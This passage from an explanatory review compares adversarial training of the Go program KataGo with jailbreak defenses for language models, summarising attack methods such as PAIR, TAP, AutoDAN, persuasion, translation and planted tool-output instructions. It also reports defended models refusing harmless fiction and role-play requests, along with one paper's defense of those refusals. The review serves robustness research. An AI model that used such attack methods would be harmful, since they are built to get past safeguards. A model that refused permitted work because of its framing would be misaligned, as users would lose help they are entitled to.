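The final version still lost to new attackers. One started from the early copy of the original attacker and never played against the versions from rounds one to eight. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program. Another, which started from the finished cyclic attacker, won 91%. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%. The attacker trained through all nine rounds did much better at high search. It won 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, but it used 26% as much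 compute as the program.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defenses took 282. Defending against a known attack takes relatively little compute, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. But the developer has to find those attacks first, which took about 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

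The length of the defense rounds gives no clear sign that learning slowed, either. In the first round, KataGo's win rate against the attacker leveled off after about 16 million training steps. Rounds two to eight lasted between 10 and 32 million steps, with no steady increase. This is only rough evidence, because Tseng and colleagues chose the stopping points by hand and the attackers differed in strength.

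### Instances or the concept?

All nine attackers in the mutual training used rings, and so did the two other attackers that beat the final version. The attackers differed in details such as the size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. One left many of its own stones open to capture, and another began the game by passing several times. These differences hardly matter to a human player, who can defend against nearly all the attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring. KataGo had learned to handle the rings it trained on, but it hadn't learned a general rule that covered the others.

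Wu points out that the general rule is harder than it sounds. Whether a ring survives can depend on its size, the number of empty points around each group, and fights elsewhere on the board, and these combine in an enormous number of ways. People can often grasp the idea from a few examples, but the network seems to need examples of most of the combinations. An attack family that looks like one trick to a person can therefore contain many separate problems for a network. Howe and colleagues found something similar in language models, where training on adversarial suffixes didn't reliably protect against the same kind of text at the start of a prompt.

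The defense did generalize to some extent. The cyclic attacker that beat the December 2023 version built nearly the same shape inside its ring every time, while the original attacker had varied that shape. Tseng and colleagues suspect that adversarial training had left fewer kinds of ring that still worked.

The number of cyclic attacks also overstates how much of KataGo's remaining weakness involves rings. Most of the attackers started from an attacker that already used rings, so they were likely to find more cyclic attacks. Only two started from the early copy that didn't use rings, and one of those found the gift attack. More attackers with different starting points might have found more attacks without rings.

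One possible explanation was that KataGo's convolutional network might misjudge a long ring of stones because it processes the board in small neighborhoods. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program, without adversarial training, using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original cyclic attacker beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without retraining, and a retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that only plays itself may never explore such positions.

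### Did the defense make KataGo easier to beat?

Comparing the attacker that won 81% of games with the original cyclic attacker gives a rough test for negative transfer. The two share their first 164 GPU-days of training, because the newer attacker started from an early copy of the original. After that, the original trained against versions of KataGo without adversarial training, while the newer one trained against the version from the ninth round of adversarial training.

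At low search, the new attacker learned to beat the defended KataGo sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the original KataGo. After 500 GPU-days, it was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits. At high search, the defended KataGo was harder to beat. The new attacker stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, with a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits, while the original attacker reached 97% against the original KataGo after 2,223 GPU-days.

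The low-search result looks like negative transfer, but there are other explanations. Tseng and colleagues had since changed the attacker's training. It now played 54% of its games on the full-size board, up from 35%, and they had adjusted many other settings, so the new attacker may have learned faster for those reasons. Luck also matters a great deal. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before abruptly finding a working strategy, and there was only one run of each kind. The defended KataGo had also become slightly weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the original version.

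The high-search result is better evidence that the defense helped, though the defense helped less than the 4% suggests. The attacker from the ninth round won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so effective attacks at high search existed. But that attacker took more than three times as much training as the original attacker, which won 72% of games against the original KataGo at ten million visits.

Both results could be true. KataGo relies heavily on its network's initial evaluation of a position when it has few visits, but with many it can follow a threat through to the capture. Adversarial training may have taught the network enough about rings for a long search to find the danger, but not enough for the network to detect it immediately. That would explain the gain at high search, but not why the defended version was beaten sooner at low search.

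A proper test would train several attackers against both versions of KataGo, using the same starting point and settings. The existing results can't show whether the order of training matters, because KataGo always trained on the original cyclic attack first. Nobody seems to have trained one copy on the gift attack and then on cyclic attacks, and another copy in the opposite order.

### Newer versions of KataGo

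In the interview, published in March 2026, Wu said that thanks to the hand-made examples, KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong. But Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some unusual combination can still make the network fail.

KataGo has since changed its design. In July, KataGo (2026) released its first official version that supports transformer networks, which it described as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. In August it announced that self-play would soon switch to them. No one seems to have published results from training a new attacker against these networks. Their greater strength is weak evidence that they can resist one, since the KataGo that lost to the original attacker was already far better than any human. The earlier experiment with a vision transformer also suggests that changing the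 design alone won't remove the weakness, although that network was weaker and had never trained on rings.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues) reports more encouraging results for a mixed design, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers and was trained on a million human games. On 24 recorded games by the original cyclic attacker, the paper's measure of the attack's success was 23.91% for this network, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional one. But because the games were recorded, the attacker couldn't change its moves in response to the new network. KataGo's own adversarial training had cut the original attacker's win rate to zero in live games, and a retrained attacker still beat KataGo.

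### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

A fixed test set measures whether known attacks still work. Someone choosing whether to rely on a defense also needs to know how hard it would be to find an attack that does. Tseng and colleagues propose a measure of this, which they call training-compute robustness. For a program π and a tolerated share of wins p, it is

R(π, p) = min { C(a) : attacker a beats π in at least a share 1 − p of games }

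Here C(a) is the compute needed to train attacker a, which may use no more compute per move than π does. An attacker won 81% of games against the ninth-round KataGo, so at 512 visits and p = 0.19, R is at most 1,401 GPU-days. Any successful attack sets an upper limit on R in this way, but a failed attack doesn't set a lower limit, because a better or luckier attacker might have succeeded with the same compute.

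An adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker can train against the finished defense, is much more informative than a fixed test, but it can still make a weak defense look robust. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained on, yet the attacker from round nine later beat all of those versions, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers may have kept refining the first strategy that worked a little and missed better ones. Early experience may therefore have limited the attackers in these experiments, but there is no clear sign that it limited the defense.

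Go is unusually easy to test this way because the rules define winning and allow at most a few hundred moves each turn. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are much harder to test, partly because nobody can define a harmful answer precisely. Automated searches also work poorly on text, and when the paper was written, people still found stronger attacks than algorithms did. So a defense may survive an automated attacker only because the attacker is weak.

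Rando and colleagues note that the original evaluations of some language-model defenses overestimated their robustness. Companies also tend to patch their models soon after someone reports an attack. This protects users, but it makes a published attack a poor test of the patched model, since the attack may fail only because the company trained against it. Rando and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent progress is against typical attacks and far less is against the worst ones.

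They recommend that researchers who want to understand robustness work on narrower problems with precise definitions, as the Go studies do. For a deployed language model, a developer can at least give several new attackers access to the finished defense, start them from different strategies, and report how their success grows with their effort. This applies even if the developer trained the model alongside its own attacker, because a new attacker could still beat a Go program after nine rounds of such training.

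## Which kinds of training carry over to new attacks?

Developers can't train a model on attacks that nobody has found, but they can choose training that depends less on the attacks they know. Researchers have tried four approaches on language models. The first is to let a program discover attacks and train the model on those. The second is to train the model to treat a disguised request the same way as the plain one. The third is to teach the model general rules about which instructions to follow. The fourth is to accept that new attacks will get through and update the defense soon after each one appears.

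Nobody seems to have compared all four on the same model against the same attacks, so we can't rank them by their success rates. How far each result applies to future attacks depends on how much the test attacks differed from the training attacks, and on whether the attacker could adapt to the finished defense.

### Training on attacks that a program discovers

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models against each other. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter version of Hermes 4, rewrites harmful requests, and the defender, Llama 3.1 8B, answers them. The attacker gets no examples of jailbreaks, only an instruction to keep the original intent. It writes eight versions of each request, and reinforcement learning makes the versions with higher rewards more likely. As with distributional adversarial training, the aim is to cover more kinds of prompt than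 a list of known attacks would.

The attacker's reward is

R = (1 − r) · (s + c)/2 · I

Here r is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 if it doesn't. The other terms run from 0 to 1: s is how specific the answer is, c is how convincing it is, and I is how well it serves the original request. Multiplying by I stops the attacker from earning rewards by making the request harmless. A perfect answer to a request that has lost nearly all its harmful intent (I = 0.1) earns 0.1, whereas averaging the answer's quality with I would give 0.55.

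Markasserithodi and colleagues trained the defender on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 rewrites that got past it. Reinforcement learning alone raised its refusals of these rewrites from 0% to only 48%. Their reinforcement learning method learns from differences between a model's answers to the same prompt, but this model usually refused every time or complied every time. The researchers therefore sampled many answers, kept the best refusals, and fine-tuned the model on them together with ordinary helpful answers.

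They then repeated the procedure with the same starting model and settings, but replaced the discovered attacks with prompts from PAIR. They tested both defenders on five attacks. TAP, like PAIR, revises prompts based on the target's replies, but explores several revisions at once. AutoDAN evolves prompts by mutation, and PAP uses persuasion techniques. The last attack translates the request into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. The table shows the average harmfulness score over two sets of 100 requests, where a refusal scores 0 and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1.

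| Test attack | No defense | Trained on PAIR | Trained on discovered attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.667 | 0.138 | 0.508 |
| TAP | 0.538 | 0.478 | 0.270 |
| AutoDAN | 0.564 | 0.457 | 0.216 |
| PAP | 0.559 | 0.535 | 0.270 |
| Translation | 0.066 | 0.103 | 0.097 |
| Mean | 0.479 | 0.342 | 0.272 |

Training on PAIR cut the mean score by 28.6%, and training on discovered attacks cut it by 43.2%. These figures understate the difference in transfer because the mean includes PAIR. Over the other four attacks, training on PAIR cut the score by 9% and training on discovered attacks cut it by 51%. Training on PAIR barely helped even against TAP, the most similar of the other attacks tested.

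This is some of the clearest evidence that training on a single family of jailbreaks can transfer weakly. It is less clear why the discovered attacks worked better. Markasserithodi and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that any sufficiently varied set of attacks would protect a model equally well, but their comparison can't do this because it used prompts from one attack method, which aren't a varied set. A mixture of several known families might have done as well, and training on an equal number of prompts from such a mixture would test this. The researchers also appear to have trained each defender only once.

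Translation is the exception to the general improvement. On JailbreakBench requests, the score rose from 0.040 to 0.115 after training on discovered attacks, and to 0.124 after training on PAIR. On BeaverTails requests, it fell slightly after both kinds of training. Refusals showed the same split between the two sets. After training on discovered attacks, they fell from 92% to 77% on JailbreakBench and rose from 54% to 69% on BeaverTails, which left the average unchanged. Since the score rose on JailbreakBench after both kinds of training, the most likely cause is something the two had in common, such as fine-tuning mostly on English text, rather than either set of attacks.

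### Were the discovered attacks really different?

The defender never trained on any of the five test attacks, so their methods were new to it. Their content was less new, because the attacker settled on fictional scenes, personas and academic settings, which many known jailbreaks also use.

The attacks could also adapt somewhat, because PAIR revises its prompts in response to the defender's refusals. Against PAIR, the model trained on discovered attacks refused only 11 to 15% of the time, compared with 8 to 11% for the undefended model. Its harmfulness score fell mostly because its answers became less useful to the attacker. Markasserithodi and colleagues also ran a standard set of fixed PAIR prompts, written for other models. None of these succeeded, so a test that used only them would have made the trained model look immune to PAIR.

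They also ran two more rounds of training, each time retraining the attacker against the latest defender. The defender's mean score on the five test attacks fell to 0.162 and then 0.115. The original attacker avoided a refusal on 51% of requests, and the retrained attackers did so on 62% and then 76%. But the answers they got were much worse, and their average harmfulness score fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22. On JailbreakBench requests it hardly changed in the last round, from 0.311 to 0.306. Each attacker was trained further from the previous one. Nobody has tried a new attacker with a different starting point, which is how Tseng and colleagues found that nine rounds of such training hadn't made KataGo safe.

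The defender became much less useful. It complied with only 44.4% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones. It answered 96% of questions about public figures, but only 16% of those about the privacy of fictional characters and 8% of harmless requests set in games or stories. Markasserithodi and colleagues give no figure for the undefended model, so the size of the drop is unknown. The defender refused none of 100 everyday requests, but these came from the same collection as its harmless training examples. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability scored out of ten, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with most of the loss in mathematics, science and the humanities.

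Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the refusals of fiction are justified because most jailbreaks use it. A developer might accept these refusals, but the model is still refusing requests because of their framing. Even with these refusals, a set of well-known handwritten persona prompts succeeded 27.8% of the time.

### Treating a disguised request like the plain one

A model often refuses a harmful request but complies when the same request comes inside a story. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded the model's answer to each plain request, then fine-tuned the model to give the same answer to a disguised version. The logit regularization used on image classifiers similarly penalizes differences between a classifier's scores for an image and for an altered copy.

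Consistency training still needs examples of disguises, so it depends on known attacks. Researchers hope the model learns to ignore disguises in general. Irpan and colleagues built between 830 and 1,330 training pairs for each model. The disguises included role-play, added strings of text, and long lists of harmless requests with a harmful one hidden among them.

In another version, they trained the model's internal activations instead of its answers. This version minimizes

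average over t and l of ‖h(disguised, t, l) − h₀(plain, t, l)‖²

where h is the activation at token t and layer l in the model being trained, and h₀ is the corresponding activation in the original model. The average covers only the text at the end that the two prompts share.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, matching answers cut the success rate of the ClearHarm set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%, while matching activations cut it only to 52.2%. But matching answers also made the model refuse more harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. The share of these it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%, compared with a fall to 95.2% after matching activations.

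Irpan and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the recorded answers come from the model itself. They fine-tuned copies of the model on "stale" answers written by an earlier generation of it. WildguardTest, in the table below, is a second set of jailbreak attempts, labeled by people.

| Model | Answers in training | ClearHarm success | WildguardTest success | Harmless look-alikes answered |
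|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 88.8% | 51.4% | 98.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Stale | 3.9% | 18.7% | 81.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Its own | 33.7% | 20.3% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stale | 11.2% | 13.9% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Its own | 2.9% | 8.4% | 73.1% |

Training on fresh answers protected Gemini against jailbreaks better than training on stale ones, but it protected the small Gemma model less well. In both models, and in a larger Gemma model, the version that stopped more jailbreaks also refused more harmless requests. The freshness of the answers therefore seems to matter less than how readily the trained model refuses. In a separate experiment on flattery, however, training Gemini on stale answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo lowered its accuracy on a general knowledge test from 90.3% to 66.4%.

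This test used stale answers but not stale attacks, so it can't show whether old attacks bias a model. Irpan and colleagues tested on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks but report only the combined results, so we also don't know how much the training carries over to new ones. The test used only fixed attacks.

### An attacker that trains against consistency

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that a model fine-tuned on recorded answers tends to memorize the disguises it has seen. In their method, the model being trained writes its own answer to the disguised request. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the plain request and rates each token of that answer. Training reduces

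δ_t = log p(y_t | disguised request) − log p₀(y_t | plain request)

Here y_t is a token of the answer, and p and p₀ are the probabilities that the model and the frozen copy, respectively, give it. Both also depend on the tokens already written. Suppose the model is about to comply and gives the word "Sure" a probability of 0.5, while the frozen copy, which would refuse the plain request, gives it 0.01. Then δ is ln 50, or about 3.9, and training makes "Sure" less likely.

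Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests, each disguised as a role-play by PAIR, and tested them on 100 other requests disguised in the same way. On these fixed prompts, both kinds of consistency training reduced the success rate from between 32 and 38% to at most 4%. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each finished defense. The attacker practiced on 15 of the test requests and got up to 40 attempts at each of 83 others. These are its success rates:

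| Model | No defense | Recorded answers | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 95% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the two Qwen models, the two training methods differed clearly under the adaptive attacker, but the difference barely showed with the fixed prompts. On gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuning on recorded answers looks perfect only because it ruined the model, whose accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 90.6% to 6.8%. Training on the model's own answers kept accuracy at 88.4%.

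The newer method also had drawbacks, despite the paper's title. Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell from 57.1% to 37.9% on a set of hard science questions and from 80.8% to 59.2% in mathematics. Han and colleagues don't report how often the models trained against jailbreaks refuse harmless role-play, where one would expect the most mistaken refusals.

These results are good evidence that a defense can hold against an attacker who keeps varying a known method, but little evidence that it can hold against new methods, because the attacker started from role-play examples in the defender's own training data. The attacker could switch to another method, but nothing encouraged it to. In Go, most attackers that started from the ring attack kept using rings. Starting the attacker from ciphers or optimized suffixes would better test whether the model had learned to ignore disguises in general.

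### Teaching a model whose instructions count

Many attacks work by persuading a model to drop its original instructions. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by source. The developer's system message ranks highest, then the user's messages, then text from web pages and other tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. If they conflict, the model should answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or refuse if it can't.

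Wallace and colleagues deliberately left some attacks out of training, including all jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and instructions planted in the output of tools other than a web browser. They compared their model with one that had similar fine-tuning but no examples of ranked instructions, a better control than a model without any of this fine-tuning. Robustness improved against every kind of attack left out of training, and by more than 30% against jailbreaks.

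The training did not include these jailbreaks, but they already existed. Some came from a public website, others were known to work on ChatGPT, and none could adapt. Wallace and colleagues also put harmless requests inside the jailbreak text. The trained model refused more of these than the comparison model did, so some of its apparent robustness is probably a reaction to the text around a request. The same check would have helped interpret the Resilience Gap of Maple and colleagues.

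The placement of the jailbreaks is another reason to doubt that the ranking explains the result. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers put them in the system message, which the model should rank highest, so the ranking alone would give it no reason to ignore them. The training may instead have made the model more resistant in general to text meant to change its behavior. That would still be useful, but it isn't the rule the model was meant to learn.

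OpenAI researchers have also trained models to reason about written safety principles before answering, a method called deliberative alignment. A model that works out what a request is really asking for should have less need to recognize how the request is disguised. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes the robustness of such reasoning in diverse and adversarial settings as an important open question.

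### The 2026 follow-up

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained the newer GPT-5-Mini on a similar ranking, with developers' messages now a separate level between the system message and the user's. They define the rule exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and C_i the set of responses that the i-th source in the ranking would accept. Then

B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if that set isn't empty, and B_{i−1} otherwise

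Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. If the user asks for an answer in French, the model can follow both instructions, so it should answer in French without revealing the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, the instructions conflict, and the model should ignore the user's request.

The training tasks are simple enough for a short program to check, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a banned word. For each task, an attacking language model writes a conflicting message, tries it on the current defender, and revises it based on the result. The attacker's parameters never change, but its attacks get harder to resist because the defender it has to beat keeps improving. Guo and colleagues left out jailbreaks because a program can't reliably judge them.

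The model's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some tests used attacks that Guo and colleagues had held out, including messages that pretend to come from the system. These may not have been entirely new, because the attacker used in training was free to explore and could have discovered the same trick. The transfer to different tasks is more convincing. In conversations about sensitive subjects, with a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7% and the model stayed about as helpful. On an internal set of attacks that plant instructions in tool outputs, robustness rose from 44% to 100%.

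People who could adapt their attacks succeeded less often against the trained model, but they still sometimes succeeded. Guo and colleagues hired 127 remote workers, who revised their attacks as they went and shared a bounty, usually $510, for successes. The workers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts against the trained model (52 per assignment, compared with 33). Adding a second copy of the model to check each response reduced the 11.7% rate to 7.1%. The assignments used the same kinds of task as the training, so the experiment tested new attacks on familiar tasks, not jailbreaks for dangerous information.

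Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker, a version of GPT-5 without safety guardrails, against the finished defender. The attacker's success rate started low but climbed throughout training, although more slowly when a monitor checked the responses. KataGo's defenses similarly held against existing attackers but failed against retrained ones.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model without the examples meant to prevent needless refusals. These examples are harmless requests that an attacker has rewritten to look forbidden. Leaving them out raised the average robustness score from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness in the safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A developer who looked only at robustness would have preferred the worse model. Even with the full training set, the model did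 slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

It's hard to know how much the rules contributed to the improvement. Like Markasserithodi and colleagues, Guo and colleagues trained the model on a stream of adaptive attacks, so the variety of attacks might explain much of the transfer. Training one copy on the ranking and another on jailbreaks, with the same attacker and the same amount of compute, would help separate the effect of the rules from the effect of variety.

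### Updating after a new attack appears

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume in *Rapid Response* that some attacks will always succeed. When they find a successful jailbreak, they generate many variations of it and use these to update a detector that checks prompts before they reach the main model. Unlike the other approaches, this one only needs to work on new versions of attacks that have already been seen.

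In one study, researchers observed examples of six attack strategies and asked a language model to write about 1,000 variations for each. The best of their five defenses fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard 2 on these variations and on harmless prompts. With a single observed example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, averaged over three protected models, and that of unseen variants by 93.6%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly.

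When Peng and colleagues used all the generated variations of the one observed example, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on average, compared with about 12% when they only repeated the example itself. The variations helped even though some were poor copies that had lost the harmful request. Filters based on text patterns worked well against the original strategies but much less well against the variants, presumably because the filters depended more on the exact wording.

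The variants stayed close to the attacks the detector had seen:

| Strategy in the observed examples | Variant in the test |
|---|---|
| A second model revises the prompt | The same, with some words translated or misspelled |
| A request nested in a table or program | A request nested in a paragraph |
| A request to add a warning instead of refusing | The same, with a further instruction to agree |
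| A long list of examples of compliance | A longer list |
| A conversation that escalates gradually | The same, with encoded messages |
| One of two simple codes | Morse code |

Some variants combined techniques the detector had already learned. For example, the nested requests in the training data already included translated and misspelled words. The test shows that a detector can catch close variants of a known attack after one example, but the test included no new attack family. Piet and colleagues found that a detector could miss most prompts from an unfamiliar automated attack, even after months of retraining on familiar jailbreaks.

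Peng and colleagues designed the variants in advance, so the attackers didn't adapt to the updated detector either. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the updates work might exploit them. An attacker could plausibly submit jailbreaks that are hard to imitate, so that the generated variations are useless.

The experiment comes close to measuring whether learning slows, since it counts how many examples a defense needs. But Peng and colleagues updated the detector on all six strategies at once, always from the same starting point, so the experiment can't show whether the tenth update would need more examples than the first. Ming and colleagues give the most detailed later account from a company, but their system also restarted from the same base model for every update.

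Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a developer can identify harmful answers afterward, even if checking every answer in real time would be too slow. Rapid response works best when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs many exchanges to do serious damage. An update the next day would be too late if a single answer could be catastrophic.
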